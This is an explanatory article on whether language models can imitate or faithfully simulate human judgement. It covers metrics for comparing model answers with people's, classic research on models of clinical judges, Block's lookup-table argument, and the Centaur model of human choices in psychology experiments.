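# Whether learned models can faithfully imitate human judgement and reasoning

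## What the question is and how agreement is measured

A language model is a computer program trained on a very large body of text to predict how a passage continues. People wrote most of that text, so researchers can also ask the program to answer as a particular person would, and they have tried this for judges, doctors and thousands of survey respondents. In the US Supreme Court, nine justices question the lawyers on each side before deciding a case. *AI-Assisted Moot Courts* (Zhang, Nadeem and colleagues, 2026) had a model play these justices in 62 cases argued in the first half of 2024. The researchers gave the model the facts, the legal question, the exchange so far and the name of the justice who spoke next, then compared its output with what that justice actually said.

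How well the models did depends on the measure. Human annotators saw pairs of possible remarks and picked the more realistic one. Remarks from the best simulator, which ran on Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro, won about 56% of their match-ups, and the justices' real remarks won 41%. But the models asked mostly one or two types of question, while the justices asked many, and the models largely left out jokes and the remarks that justices aim at each other. When the researchers had a lawyer abruptly start arguing for the other side, the simulated justices objected less than 10% of the time. These models date from 2024 and 2025, and stronger ones may well do better, but relying on a single measure would still be a problem.

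The question is whether a model trained on human writing can give the answers a person would give, even when the questions are unfamiliar or call for long thought. The *target* is the person or group whose judgements the model has to reproduce. *Imitation* means producing the target's answers by any process. Whether the model also reaches them by steps like the target's own is a separate question.

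A model can judge correctly and still fail to imitate a human judge. In *Judge AI*, Posner and Saran (2026) gave OpenAI's GPT-4o a simulated war-crimes appeal that 31 US federal judges had decided in an earlier experiment. The experiment varied how sympathetic the defendant appeared, which legally should not affect the decision, and whether the lower court's decision fitted precedent, which should. GPT-4o followed precedent and ignored the sympathetic portrayal, while the judges were swayed by it. On this evidence GPT-4o was arguably the better judge, but it imitated the 31 judges poorly.

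Agreement also depends on whose answers a model is compared with. In *Do Language Models Share Your Doctor's Priorities?* (2026), 25 physicians and 12 language models chose a course of action in the same 50 clinical cases. Pairs of physicians agreed on 38% to 82% of the cases, so there was no single answer shared by all physicians for a model to match. Model-physician pairs agreed on 28% to 76%. An individual's judgements can still be consistent enough for a model to learn. *The Judge Variable* (Zambrano, 2025) found that models each fitted to one French appeal judge's past child-custody rulings predicted that judge better than a model fitted to all the judges together, even though the pooled model had 20 to 100 times as many rulings.

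A good enough imitation would let researchers try out surveys and experiments on simulated participants before paying real ones. The question also matters for AI safety because some proposals for safe AI use a model in place of human judgement, sometimes the judgement people would reach after long reflection. Such a proposal is only as sound as the model's imitation of that judgement.

### How a language model learns from human text

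Training starts from a neural network, which is a very large set of adjustable numbers ("weights") arranged in layers. Developers feed it text split into tokens, which are words or pieces of words. At each point the network assigns a probability to every possible next token, and the training procedure adjusts the weights so that the token that really came next would have received a higher probability. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), a survey of the field by more than 100 independent experts, reports that training uses billions or trillions of examples and takes weeks or months. The reason to expect the network to resemble people at all is that picking up how judges argue helps it predict how a court opinion continues, and picking up what parents worry about helps it predict a reply on a parenting forum.

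This stage produces a *base model*. *What Broke & Why* (2026), a book on the later stages of training, explains that a base model continues the user's text instead of answering it. Given a survey question, it may produce an answer, or it may produce four more survey questions if such text usually continues that way.

*Post-training* is the later training that turns a base model into an assistant or a reasoning model. *On the Methodological Pitfalls of Evaluating Base LLMs for Reasoning* (2025) describes the aim of post-training as getting the model to follow users' instructions, which includes answering correctly. Developers usually begin by training the model on instructions paired with good responses. Next they collect people's preferences between pairs of answers and adjust the weights to make the preferred answers more likely. For mathematics and programming, they reward the model for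 succeeding at tasks whose results a computer can check. These methods select for answers that people like or that are correct. People often give answers that are neither, so there is some reason to suspect that post-training makes a model less like them.

Researchers also have to get answers from base models and assistants in different ways. *SIMBENCH* (Hu, Baumann and colleagues, 2025), a benchmark covering 20 datasets of human answers, took a base model's prediction from the probabilities the model gave to the answer letters as the next token. It asked assistants to state percentages instead ("Option A: 30%, Option B: 70%"), because their stated percentages were closer to the human figures than their token probabilities were. Comparing a base model with an assistant therefore also involves comparing these two methods.

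### Accuracy and retest agreement

The simplest score is *accuracy*, the share of questions on which the model gives the same answer as the target. For answers on a scale, *Digital Twins are Funhouse Mirrors* (Peng, Gui and colleagues, 2025) defines a graded version as one minus the average distance between the two answers divided by the length of the scale. If a person answers 5 on a scale from 1 to 7 and the model answers 6, the model scores 0.833.

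Neither version means much without knowing what a program would score by always giving the most common answer or by answering at random. In *Do Judges Behave Like Algorithms?*, Manchanda, Chen and colleagues (2026) collected 22,361 bail decisions by magistrates in Harris County, Texas. The magistrate did not grant release on a personal bond in 82.5% of them, so a program that always predicted refusal would be right 82.5% of the time without containing any information about any magistrate. The paper also reports balanced accuracy, the average of the accuracy on granted cases and the accuracy on refused ones, on which the same program would score 50%. Under the graded measure of Peng and colleagues, random answers score 0.629.

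People do not always agree with themselves, either. *AI Simulations Grounded in Rich Self-Reports Increase Accuracy and Reduce Distortion* (Park, Zou and colleagues, 2024) reports that 1,052 adults gave matching answers 79.5% of the time when asked questions from the General Social Survey, a long-running US opinion survey, twice, two weeks apart. This figure is the *retest agreement*, and it serves as a benchmark for a model's accuracy. Random guessing would have matched 35% of the answers, and giving everyone the most common answer to each question would have matched 59.3%. Manchanda and colleagues report a rough counterpart for magistrates. The same magistrate ruled the same way on similar cases 76% of the time, while two different magistrates did so only about 55% of the time. Some of the remaining 24% may reflect real differences between defendants, since the cases were similar but not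 identical.

Researchers often divide a model's accuracy by the retest figure, and the result can exceed 100%. Suppose Maria answers yes to a question 80% of the time, independently on each asking. The chance that she says yes twice is 0.8 × 0.8 = 0.64, and the chance that she says no twice is 0.2 × 0.2 = 0.04, so she agrees with herself 68% of the time. A model that always answers yes agrees with her 80% of the time, which is 118% of her retest agreement. The model scores higher because Maria's second answer varies randomly and the model's answer doesn't.

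A model that copies Maria perfectly also answers yes on a random 80% of occasions. It agrees with her 68% of the time, twelve points less than a model that always answers yes. A model can therefore score higher on accuracy by leaving out variation that a faithful imitation should have.

The same effect appears when a model has to learn from noisy answers. Richie, Grover and Tsui (2022), in *Inter-annotator agreement is not the ceiling of machine learning performance*, simulated two annotators who sorted items by the same rule but with a lot of randomness in each decision, and trained a simple model on their labels. On Cohen's kappa, a scale where 0 is the agreement expected by chance and 1 is perfect agreement, the annotators' agreement with each other was 0.16, and the model's agreement with them was about 0.35. Richie and colleagues point out that the two annotators could equally be one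 person asked twice, since they shared one rule. The model can lose this advantage when the annotators rely on information that it lacks.

So retest agreement is a benchmark, not an upper limit on accuracy. That limit depends on how a person's wavering is spread over the questions, which can't be determined from a single retest figure. If every survey question had been yes-or-no, with independent answers each time, retest agreement of 79.5% would be compatible with a best possible accuracy anywhere from 79.5% to about 88%. The best possible accuracy would be 79.5% if people had firm answers to some questions and chose at random between yes and no on the rest, and about 88% if they wavered equally on all of them.

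### Log loss

*Log loss* uses the model's probabilities, not just its top answer. If the model gave probability q to the answer the person chose, the loss on that answer is −log q. The score is the average loss over all answers, and lower is better. With natural logarithms, the loss is 0.11 if the model gave the person's answer a probability of 90%, 2.30 if it gave 10%, and infinite if it gave zero. Pre-training reduces the same quantity, with the next token in place of a person's choice.

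The expected log loss splits into two parts. Write p for the probabilities with which the person gives each answer, and q for the model's probabilities. Then

expected log loss = −Σ p log q = H(p) + KL(p‖q)

where H(p) = −Σ p log p and KL(p‖q) = Σ p log(p/q). The entropy H(p) is the person's own randomness, which no model can remove. The Kullback–Leibler divergence KL(p‖q) is the model's error. It is zero when the model's probabilities equal the person's and positive otherwise.

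For Maria, H(p) is 0.50. A model that gives yes a probability of 80% has an expected loss of exactly 0.50, none of which is error. A model that gives yes 50% has an expected loss of 0.69, of which 0.19 is error. A model that gives yes 99% has an expected loss of 0.93, worse than the 50% model, because its loss is so large on the days when she says no. The 80% and 99% models have the same accuracy, since yes is the top answer of both.

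H(p) is usually unknown, because most people answer a question only once. But it is the same for any two models scored on the same human answers, so any difference between their expected losses is a difference in error. Log loss is therefore well suited to comparing models. *Post-training makes large language models less human-like* (2026) uses it on individual responses from psychology experiments to compare post-trained models with their base models.

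What counts as the person's own randomness also depends on the model's input. If the input contains the question but no information about who is answering, H(p) includes differences between people as well as variation in each person's own answers.

### Distances between answer distributions

Sometimes the target is a group, and the thing to predict is how its answers divide. *Total variation distance* is half the sum of the absolute differences between two sets of percentages. Suppose 70% of people would flip a switch to divert a runaway train from five victims towards two, and a model predicts 75%. The distance is 0.05. Hu and colleagues convert such distances into a score by comparison with an even split. The even split is 0.20 away from the human answers here, so the model has closed three quarters of that gap and scores 75 out of 100. A model that predicted 95% would be 0.25 away and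 would score −25. (In the benchmark itself they divide by the average gap over a whole dataset, since a question on which people really do split evenly would otherwise mean dividing by zero.)

Total variation does not measure how far off a wrong answer is. Park and colleagues use the *earth mover's distance*, which counts steps along the scale. If everybody answers 4 on a five-point scale, a model that puts everybody at 5 is one step away and a model that puts everybody at 1 is three steps away, but total variation is 1 in both cases. Types of question have no order, so Zhang and colleagues compared them using the Jensen–Shannon divergence, a relative of the Kullback–Leibler divergence that stays finite when one side never uses a category. The simulated justices fell short on this measure, among others.

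A match between distributions does not show whether the model predicts individuals' answers correctly. A model could reproduce the 70–30 split exactly but predict "no" only for people who would say yes, and so be right about only 40 people in 100.

### Two kinds of correlation

Many studies report a correlation between the model's answers and people's. There are two quite different ways to compute it, and the gap between them can be enormous. Here is a made-up survey with a seven-point scale, in which the model gives everyone the average answer:

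| | Question 1 | Question 2 | Question 3 | Question 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ana | 7 | 3 | 2 | 5 |
| Ben | 6 | 4 | 1 | 6 |
| Cleo | 5 | 5 | 3 | 4 |
| Model, for each of them | 6 | 4 | 2 | 5 |

Correlating across the questions for each person gives high values of 0.95 for Ana, 0.97 for Ben and 0.76 for Cleo. The model's graded accuracy is 0.89. But the model predicts the same answer for everyone, so its answers can't distinguish people who score high from people who score low. Correlating across the people for each question therefore gives an undefined result, which Peng and colleagues set to zero.

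The high figures arise because some statements are popular with nearly everyone and others are not. A model can learn this without knowing anything about Ana, so the correlation across people is a better measure of whether it captures her in particular. Peng and colleagues measured this correlation for digital twins (models that receive information about one real person and answer as that person) and found an average of about 0.20. They note that an earlier study with a much higher figure had correlated across questions.

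Correlation across people also has a weakness, because it ignores how high or low the answers are. In an example from the same paper, two people rate their lack of control at 2 and 4 out of 7. A model that predicts 3 for both is off by one point each time. So is a model that predicts 3 and 5, but it gets the order right and its correlation is perfect.

### Error consistency

Two judges can be equally accurate and err on different cases. Suppose each of them decides 100 cases that have a known right answer, and each gets 90 right. If they stumble over the same ten cases, they are both right or both wrong on all 100. If their mistakes never coincide, that number drops to 80. Geirhos, Meding and Wichmann (2020), in *Beyond accuracy*, proposed *error consistency* to tell such pairs apart. It starts from the overlap that chance alone would produce, which for these judges is 0.9 × 0.9 + 0.1 × 0.1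 = 0.82, the same kind of sum as for Maria's two answers. It then expresses the observed overlap as a share of the room left above chance:

κ = (observed overlap − chance overlap) / (1 − chance overlap)

The judges who make identical mistakes score 1. Those whose mistakes never coincide score (0.80 − 0.82) / 0.18, or about −0.11, and a pair that shares five mistakes scores 0.44.

Geirhos and colleagues applied the measure to people and image-recognition networks that had classified the same pictures. The networks' errors fell on the same pictures more consistently than people's did, but the consistency between networks and people was little above chance. Five years later, *LAION-C* (2025) found values between 0.15 and 0.45 for newer vision models against people, still far below 1. *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight* (2025) applies the idea to language models and notes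 two shortcomings: the measure counts two wrong answers as a match even when they differ, and it does not use the models' probabilities. The measure also needs a right answer to identify errors, which opinion surveys, and arguably bail hearings, do not have.

Even a perfect score would not show how the model reached its answers. Geirhos and colleagues treat shared errors as necessary but not sufficient for a shared strategy. They give the example of Quicksort and Mergesort, two sorting programs that return the same list for every input but use different procedures.

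## The difference between imitating a reasoner and simulating one

Psychologists ran into this difference long before language models existed, when they began writing formulas to predict the judgements of individual clinicians. Hoffman (1960), in *The Paramorphic Representation of Clinical Judgment*, had people rate the intelligence of 100 others from nine measures of each. For each rater he looked for the weighted sum

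J = A₁X₁ + A₂X₂ + … + A₉X₉

that came closest to the rater's judgements J, where the Xs are the nine measures and the As are the weights. For one rater, the sum and the judgements had a correlation of 0.95. When the same rater repeated the task several days later, the two sets of ratings correlated at only 0.88.

Hoffman warned against concluding that this rater was adding up weighted measures. If the formula X + Y reproduces a judge's decisions perfectly, then so does √(X² + Y² + 2XY), which is a longer way to calculate the same number (as long as X + Y isn't negative). We can't tell from the decisions which formula the judge uses, or whether the judge uses either. Hoffman called such formulas *paramorphic*, a term he took from mineralogy. Calcite and aragonite are both calcium carbonate, so a chemist's analysis gives the same result for each, but their crystals have different structures,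 and mineralogists call one a paramorph of the other. Similarly, a paramorphic model reproduces a person's judgements but doesn't establish how the person reaches them.

Asking judges how they reason doesn't settle the matter either. One psychologist in Hoffman's paper described an elaborate way of judging sociability from eight personality scores, in which some scores counted only in pairs and only when both were extreme. A formula based on this description correlated with the psychologist's ratings at 0.88, while a plain weighted sum correlated at 0.91. Hoffman suggested that people may like to think of themselves as more complex than they are. But this was a single psychologist, and there are many ways to turn a page of description into a formula, so this formula may not have captured the description accurately.

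### Why a model can judge better than the person it copies

Goldberg (1970), in *Man Versus Model of Man*, tested how accurate formulas of this kind are. Twenty-nine clinical psychologists had rated 861 psychiatric patients on a scale from least to most psychotic, using 11 scores from a personality questionnaire. Goldberg fitted a weighted sum to each psychologist's ratings without using the patients' actual diagnoses, then compared the ratings and the models' predictions with those diagnoses. The correlation with the diagnoses was 0.28 for the average psychologist and 0.31 for the average model. Of the 29 models, 86% were more accurate than the psychologists they were fitted to. When Goldberg fitted the models to a tenth of the patients and tested them on the rest, 72% were still more accurate.

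His explanation rests on an equation from earlier research on judgement:

judge's accuracy = G·Rₑ·Rₛ + C·√(1 − Rₑ²)·√(1 − Rₛ²)

model's accuracy = G·Rₑ

Rₛ is the correlation between the psychologist's ratings and the weighted sum fitted to them, 0.77 on average. Rₑ is the correlation between the diagnoses and the weighted sum that best predicts them, 0.46. G is the correlation between the two sums, 0.68. C is the correlation between what the sums leave unexplained in the ratings and in the diagnoses, 0.08. With these averages, the psychologist's accuracy is roughly 0.24 + 0.05 = 0.29, and the model's is 0.31.

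The psychologist loses accuracy in the first term because Rₛ is below 1. People get tired and distracted, and they rate the same profile differently on different days. The model is consistent, but it lacks the second term, which is a small amount of real insight that no weighted sum can express. For these patients, the inconsistency reduced accuracy more than the insight improved it, so the model was the better judge, although lacking both made it a less faithful imitation. Goldberg's data support this explanation. Averaging the ratings of all 29 psychologists cancels out most of their random error, and the model lost its advantage when most of that noise was removed: the averaged ratings scored 0.35, while a model of them scored 0.33.

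One might still think that the model must have captured the psychologist's way of weighing the evidence, or it couldn't have done so well. Dawes (1979), in *The Robust Beauty of Improper Linear Models in Decision Making*, shows that this doesn't follow. Dawes and a colleague replaced the weights with random numbers, keeping only the right signs, so that a good test score always counted in an applicant's favour. They also tried giving every measure the same weight. These are the average correlations with the true outcome in five studies:

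| What the judges predicted | Judges | Models of the judges | Random weights | Equal weights |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Neurosis or psychosis | 0.28 | 0.31 | 0.30 | 0.34 |
| Students' grades (judges in Illinois) | 0.33 | 0.50 | 0.51 | 0.60 |
| Students' grades (judges in Oregon) | 0.37 | 0.43 | 0.51 | 0.60 |
| Later ratings by teachers | 0.19 | 0.25 | 0.39 | 0.48 |
| Values of ellipses | 0.84 | 0.89 | 0.84 | 0.97 |

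Random weights did about as well as the judges' own, and equal weights did better in every study. The correct formula is known for the last row because the experimenters set the true values themselves, by multiplying an ellipse's size, shape and greyness in pairs and adding the products. A plain sum still correlated with those values at 0.97, so even a near-perfect correlation can come from the wrong kind of formula.

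Dawes knew of one published exception, in which most of 43 bank loan officers predicted bankruptcies better than the models of their judgement did. When Goldberg rescaled the financial ratios and reanalysed the data, 72% of the models outperformed the officers they were modelled on.

### Weak and strong equivalence

The cognitive scientist Zenon Pylyshyn distinguished two ways in which a program can match a person. The two are *weakly equivalent* if they give the same output for every input, and *strongly equivalent* if they also use the same procedure. *Re: Pylyshyn: Against Imagery*, a post in an online discussion of Pylyshyn's work, explains that the procedures have to match at the level of the program, regardless of hardware. A network running on computer chips could therefore be strongly equivalent to a judge with a brain. Quicksort and Mergesort are only weakly equivalent, even on identical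 computers, because they sort by different procedures.

Imitation aims to give the same answers as the target over some range of questions (weak equivalence). A *faithful simulation* gives the same answers because it goes through steps that correspond to the target's, so its answers also match on new kinds of question.

Whether the steps correspond depends on what counts as a step. Suppose one person works out 3 × 4 by recalling the times table and another adds 3 four times. They follow the same procedure only if multiplication counts as a single step. *Using Functional Analysis to Explain Cognition*, a textbook chapter, deals with this by first identifying a system's basic operations, which it calls the architecture. It describes four kinds of evidence about a person's procedure: which problems are harder, what errors the person makes, what intermediate states they pass through, and whether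 a change in their beliefs alters an operation, in which case the operation isn't basic.

*Confirmation and the Computational Paradigm* argues that psychologists can't use processing times and verbal reports to decide between rival programs unless each kind of state in the program corresponds to a kind of brain state, so they would also need evidence from the brain. If that is right, behavioural evidence can narrow down the possible procedures but can't establish strong equivalence.

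### Block's lookup table

The philosopher Ned Block described an extreme case of weak equivalence in *Psychologism and Behaviorism* (Block, 1981). He imagined a machine that stores every possible hour-long typed conversation in which one side always replies sensibly. Programmers have written these conversations in advance, perhaps by working out what Block's Aunt Bertha would reply to each remark. When the user types a sentence, the machine finds the conversations that begin with it, picks one and prints the next line. After each further remark, it does the same with the whole conversation so far. The machine has a sensible reply to anything, but Block thought it had "the intelligence of a toaster", because the programmers had done all the thinking. He concluded that whether behaviour is intelligent depends partly on what produces it.

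One objection is that nobody could build the machine. Block estimated that even if there were only 10¹⁵ meaningful 20-word sentences, an hour's conversation of 100 sentences would require 10¹⁵⁰⁰ entries, more than the number of particles in the universe. He replied that his counterexample only had to be possible, because he was attacking a claim about what intelligence *is*, namely the capacity to respond sensibly to anything. Another objection is that the machine only works for conversations of a fixed length. Block answered that programmers could in principle make a list for any length, and that people can't talk forever either.

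Another objection is that Block changed the meaning of "intelligent". He answered with the example of a man who plays two chess grandmasters at once and copies each one's moves against the other. The man plays brilliantly, but once we learn his method, we stop treating his play as a sign of intelligence, so our ordinary concept already takes the process into account. Block also denied being prejudiced against unfamiliar minds. His argument rules out one kind of process without requiring the human kind, so Martians who behaved like us but thought by quite different methods could be intelligent.

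Some defenders of the behavioural view might require the machine to avoid a search that grows exponentially with the length of the conversation. Block took this as a concession, since it is a condition on the machine's process. He also thought it wouldn't help, because a computer that predicted what you would type by calculating the path of every particle in your body could meet this requirement and still not be intelligent.

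Block's two machines differ in how they resemble a person. The list would imitate Aunt Bertha perfectly for an hour without simulating her at all. The particle computer would be about as faithful a simulation as there could be, because whatever happens in you as you change your mind has a counterpart in the calculation. So a model can faithfully simulate a reasoner even if Block is right that it isn't intelligent.

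### A judge who stops multiplying

Suppose a judge gives three months in prison per point of severity for offences up to severity 5. For more severe offences, she instead rereads the file and weighs the defendant's motive. Researchers train a model on a thousand of her sentences, all for severities 1 to 5, and it learns to multiply by three. It gets all 500 test cases from the same range right. For a case of severity 8, the model gives 24 months, but the judge gives 12 after reading that the defendant forged prescriptions to get medicine for his sick wife.

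The model had the right procedure for severities 1 to 5, since the judge multiplies there too. But it lacked the rest of her procedure, which did not show up in the data. More tests on the same range would never have revealed this. Goldberg's tests on new patients had the same limitation, because the new patients came from the same pool as the old ones.

Multiplying by three is also only one of infinitely many rules that fit the training data. Here is another, with s for severity:

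months = 3s − (s − 1)(s − 2)(s − 3)(s − 4)(s − 5) / 210

For severities 1 to 5, one of the brackets is zero, so the formula gives exactly 3s. At severity 8 it gives 12 months, the same as the judge, but at severity 9 it gives minus five months. So a correct answer on one new case is also weak evidence that a formula follows the judge's reasoning.

Suppose the researchers now add several hundred serious cases with their files. Most defendants in these files who acted out of need were also first offenders, and the model learns to shorten sentences for first offenders rather than for need. It will do well on further cases like these, so the researchers have to change the evidence to find the error. They rewrite a file so that a first offender acted out of greed, and the judge's sentence goes up while the model's stays the same.

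Researchers can also change the intermediate steps. Suppose the judge writes "acted out of need" in her notes before she decides on a prison sentence, and a clerk changes the note to "acted out of greed". If she relies on her notes, the sentence will be longer. In a faithful simulation, making the same change to the corresponding step in the model lengthens its sentence by about as much. If the model's sentence doesn't change, that step played no part in producing it.

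### A criterion for faithful simulation

These cases suggest a usable criterion: a simulation is faithful to the degree that its match with the target survives new cases, changed evidence and interventions on intermediate steps. To put it more exactly, let p(a | x) be the probability that the target gives answer a to case x, and q(a | x) the model's probability. Imitation on a range of cases requires

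q(a | x) ≈ p(a | x) for every case x in the range.

Faithful simulation requires this for cases unlike the training data as well, including cases with altered evidence. It also requires

q(a | x, m ← m′) ≈ p(a | x, m ← m′),

where m ← m′ means forcing an intermediate step m to come out as m′, both in the target and at the corresponding point in the model. The Kullback–Leibler divergence can measure how far apart the two sides are.

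The requirement about intermediate steps excludes machines like Block's. Within its hour, his list matches Aunt Bertha's replies to every possible remark, even when the remark is new or the user changes the evidence. But the list never weighs a motive or recalls a fact, so an experimenter has no intermediate step to change. This requirement is also the hardest to test. Experimenters can't alter a single thought in a judge's head, so they have to rely on notes and other outward steps. A separate body of evidence addresses whether a language model's written reasoning produces its answers.

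Faithfulness by this criterion is a matter of degree and depends on the tests. *Identity from the Outside* (Brunet, 2026) makes a similar point about copies of particular people, though only about their outward behaviour. Anyone reporting a likeness score has to specify who is judging, for how long and over how many exchanges, because a spouse may notice things that a stranger doesn't. Brunet also argues that a copy should match the range of responses a person *might* give, rather than the one they happened to give. The criterion also takes this range into account, because it compares probabilities.

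### Does good prediction require the same process?

The distinction arguably matters less in practice than in philosophy. No computer can store 10¹⁵⁰⁰ conversations, so a model that does well on long, unfamiliar ones must be computing its answers somehow. If the training data are varied enough, perhaps the most efficient way to predict people is to reason as they do. Yudkowsky (2023), in *GPTs are Predictors, not Imitators*, cites a similar remark by Ilya Sutskever, a co-founder of OpenAI, that learning to predict text means learning to predict the processes that produced it.

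Systematic errors are the best example. A child who always subtracts the smaller digit from the larger will write 52 − 17 = 45. A model could memorise thousands of the child's wrong answers, or learn the one faulty rule that produces them. A reply to Yudkowsky's post argues more generally that the simplest way to predict a systematic error is often to emulate the process behind it. Another commenter appeals to the good regulator theorem, a result from control theory that says anything that controls a system well must in some sense be a model of it. This is weaker support, since being "a model of it" can mean much less than going through the same steps.

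The main counterargument is Hoffman's, that many processes fit the same data. *Using Machine Learning to Guide Cognitive Modeling* (Agrawal, Peterson and Griffiths, 2019) tested it on about 12.5 million answers from Moral Machine, an online game in which players decide whom a driverless car should spare. A neural network predicted 77.4% of the choices. A simple model, which added up a value for each character and adjusted for two moral principles, predicted 76.3%. Despite their similar overall accuracy, the two models differed widely on a dilemma in which a pregnant woman was crossing illegally and a cat legally. Players saved the woman 78% of the time, while the network predicted 80% and the simple model 41%.

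Agrawal and colleagues' next step gives some support to both sides. They identified the kinds of dilemma on which the network did better and added corresponding principles to the simple model, such as one for choices between humans and animals. This raised its accuracy to 77.1%, so two very different models had almost the same score. But adding the same principles to the network's inputs made no difference once it had enough data, and Agrawal and colleagues concluded that it had already learned them. Training on this much data had apparently led the network to distinctions that people really make. With fewer than about 100,000 choices, it had no advantage over the simple models.

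Varied data help by ruling out any rival process that disagrees with the person on a recorded case. One case of severity 9, for example, would rule out the formula that gave minus five months. Researchers have applied this idea in Centaur, a language model that they trained on people's choices in many psychology experiments. But varied data can't rule out processes that differ from the person's only on cases nobody has recorded. A process that is easy for a brain may also be hard for a network. A writer can spend a day on a paragraph, while the network has a fixed number of layers in which to predict each word.

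### Predicting people can be harder than being one

Yudkowsky disputes the common assumption that a model trained on human text can't become more capable than the people who wrote it. He points out that predicting a text can be much harder than writing it. For example, a hash function turns a message into a string of characters and is very hard to reverse. Anyone with a computer can pick a message, compute its hash and publish the hash followed by the message. A model predicting that text gets the hash first, so it must either reverse the function or spread its probability over a huge number of possible messages.

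The same can hold for predicting people. In the sentencing example, the judge reads the motive in the file. A model that sees only the charge sheet would have to guess the motive from small hints in the wording, a skill the judge never needs. Yudkowsky makes a similar point about mistakes. He compares the model to an actress who knows someone well enough to predict their errors and reproduce them on stage, without being as error-prone herself. He concludes that it would be surprising if GPTs, OpenAI's family of language models, ended up thinking as humans do.

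The point about difficulty holds up better than this conclusion. One reply to the post observes that we can't infer much about what a particular network learns from what its training objective would reward in the limit. Human drives lead some people to try to predict lottery numbers, but nobody infers that they succeed. Predicting someone's random errors would also waste most of a network's limited capacity, while emulation may be the most efficient way to predict the systematic ones. Astral Codex Ten's *Next-Token Predictor Is An AI's Job, Not Its Species* adds that human brains also learn by predicting their next sensory input, and this doesn't make every human thought a prediction. So knowing what task a system was trained on isn't enough to determine what kind of thinking it uses to perform that task.

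Still, a model could imitate a reasoner the way an actress plays a part, and matching answers wouldn't reveal this. To predict that the child will write 45, the model might first work out the correct answer, 35, and then apply what it has learned about the child's mistakes. Its predictions would be right every time, even though it computes a correct answer that the child never reaches.

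## Predicting people's choices across many experiments

Most psychological models of choice cover one kind of task. Prospect theory, for example, predicts which gambles people will take, but not how they learn or plan. Early neural-network models of choice were just as narrow, and many also dealt with gambles, such as a choice between $30 for certain and an 80% chance of $40. People answer such questions inconsistently, so a network with no prior training needs a great many answers to find the pattern. In *Cognitive Model Priors for Predicting Human Decisions*, Bourgin, Peterson and colleagues (2019) trained networks first on artificial choices generated by an existing psychological model, then on real choices. This helped most when real choices were scarce. They also released a dataset of more than 240,000 human judgements on over 13,000 gambling problems.

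Binz, Akata and colleagues (2025), in *A foundation model to predict and capture human cognition*, present Centaur, a single model that they claim can predict and simulate human behaviour "in any experiment expressible in natural language".

### Turning experiments into text

Binz and colleagues combined data from 160 psychology experiments, with 60,092 participants and about 10.7 million choices, into a dataset called Psych-101. Most of the experiments concern learning and decision-making. The researchers wrote out each participant's whole session as text, starting with the instructions. In one experiment, people had to learn which shapes belonged to category E and which to category K. In the transcript, the participant sees a small black triangle, presses K, and learns that the correct category is E, then moves on to the next shape. In a "bandit" task, people choose repeatedly between options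 that give different numbers of points, and the transcript lists every choice with the points it earned. A model predicting someone's fiftieth choice can therefore read the previous forty-nine, and much of the later dispute concerns those earlier choices.

The starting point for Centaur was Llama 3.1 70B, a language model from Meta with 70 billion weights. Binz and colleagues left these weights as they were and added a pair of small matrices, L₁ and L₂, next to each large weight matrix W. An input X to that part of the network then produces

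Y = XW + αXL₁L₂

instead of XW, where α sets the strength of the addition. The small matrices have only eight columns and eight rows respectively, so together they amount to 0.15% of Llama's weights. Training adjusted only these matrices, and it reduced the log loss on the participants' responses alone, so Centaur got no credit for predicting the instructions or the payoffs. One pass through the data took about five days on a single graphics processor.

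### New people and new tasks

Binz and colleagues trained Centaur on 90% of the participants and tested it on the other 10%. They also tested it on experiments that Psych-101 doesn't contain. These are the average log losses:

| Test | Centaur | Llama | Specialised model |
|---|---|---|---|
| New participants in the Psych-101 experiments | 0.44 | 0.58 | 0.56 |
| A familiar task with a new story | 0.51 | 0.63 | 0.61 |
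| A bandit task with three options | 0.42 | 0.62 | 0.98 |
| Logical reasoning | 1.65 | 1.92 | none |

A model that always gave a probability of 64% to the choice the person made would have a loss of 0.44. The equivalent probability for the specialised models is 57%.

In the second row, participants in the familiar version chose spaceships that took them to planets with treasure, and the new version replaced the spaceships with magic carpets. The third row changes the structure of the task, since Psych-101 has bandit tasks with two options and with more than three, but none with three. The specialised model, fitted to a two-option task, did little better than guessing each option with equal probability, which would score 1.10. The last row tests logical reasoning, which the researchers deliberately kept out of the training data. Centaur improved on Llama there too, but only from the equivalent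 of about 15% to 19%. It also had a lower loss than Llama on six other kinds of task, including moral dilemmas and economic games, though on one of them, a long sequence of linked decisions, the difference could easily be due to chance.

Binz and colleagues report that Centaur predicted new participants' choices better than the specialised models in all but one experiment. Centaur's critics put this at 159 of 160, but the 14 specialised models cover most of the experiments, not all, so there were fewer than 160 comparisons.

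The contests also varied in difficulty. For many bandit tasks the rival was the Rescorla–Wagner model, a standard account of learning in which a person's estimate V of an option moves part of the way towards each new payoff r:

V ← V + α(r − V)

Here α is the person's learning rate. For memory tests such as digit span, where people repeat back a list of digits, the competing model was much weaker. An earlier version of the paper, *Centaur* (2024), describes it as a table of how likely people are to give each response when a particular response is correct. Such a table doesn't represent memory, so beating it is no evidence that Centaur remembers and forgets as people do.

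The specialised models were also all at a disadvantage because they used the same settings, such as the learning rate, for every participant. Psychologists usually fit these models to each person separately. Centaur can infer from someone's first twenty choices that they are cautious or quick to learn, which a model with fixed settings can't do.

In a further analysis, Binz and colleagues used two datasets in which each question stands alone, one of gambles and one of choices between money now and more money later. When Centaur had to predict each answer without seeing the person's other answers, it only matched the specialised models, so its advantage on these datasets came from the earlier answers. Using them can still be good imitation, because people also judge what someone will do from what they have done before. But Centaur may also be relying on much simpler habits in the answers,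 such as a tendency to press the same key twice.

### Predicting the next choice and acting alone

Suppose someone picks the left-hand option 55 times, then switches to the right-hand option for 45 choices because the left one stops giving rewards. A rule that always predicts a repeat of the last choice gets 98 of the 99 choices after the first right, because each prediction is based on the person's actual previous choice. If we use the rule to simulate the game, so that each prediction is based on the rule's own previous choice, it picks the same option forever.

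Namazova, Brondetta and colleagues (2025), in *Not Yet AlphaFold for the Mind*, tested whether Centaur has this weakness. They compared its predictions of the next choice with what it did when it received only its own previous choices. In their first task, one option paid off 80% of the time and the other 20%, and after 50 choices the odds swapped. Centaur predicted choices better than an assistant version of Llama did, but when it played alone it adapted only weakly to the swap. In some runs it kept choosing the option that no longer paid. Llama was the worse predictor and yet it switched more convincingly. (The choices to predict came from a Rescorla–Wagner model rather than from people, although people do switch in such tasks.)

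The second task was part of Centaur's training data. Participants first make four choices that the experimenter dictates, then either one free choice or six. People with six choices left more often try the option they know less about, since they still have time to use what they learn. Centaur predicted people's choices here about as well as the specialised model. When it generated its own choices, it didn't reproduce this difference between short and long games, and its choices didn't improve over a game as people's do.

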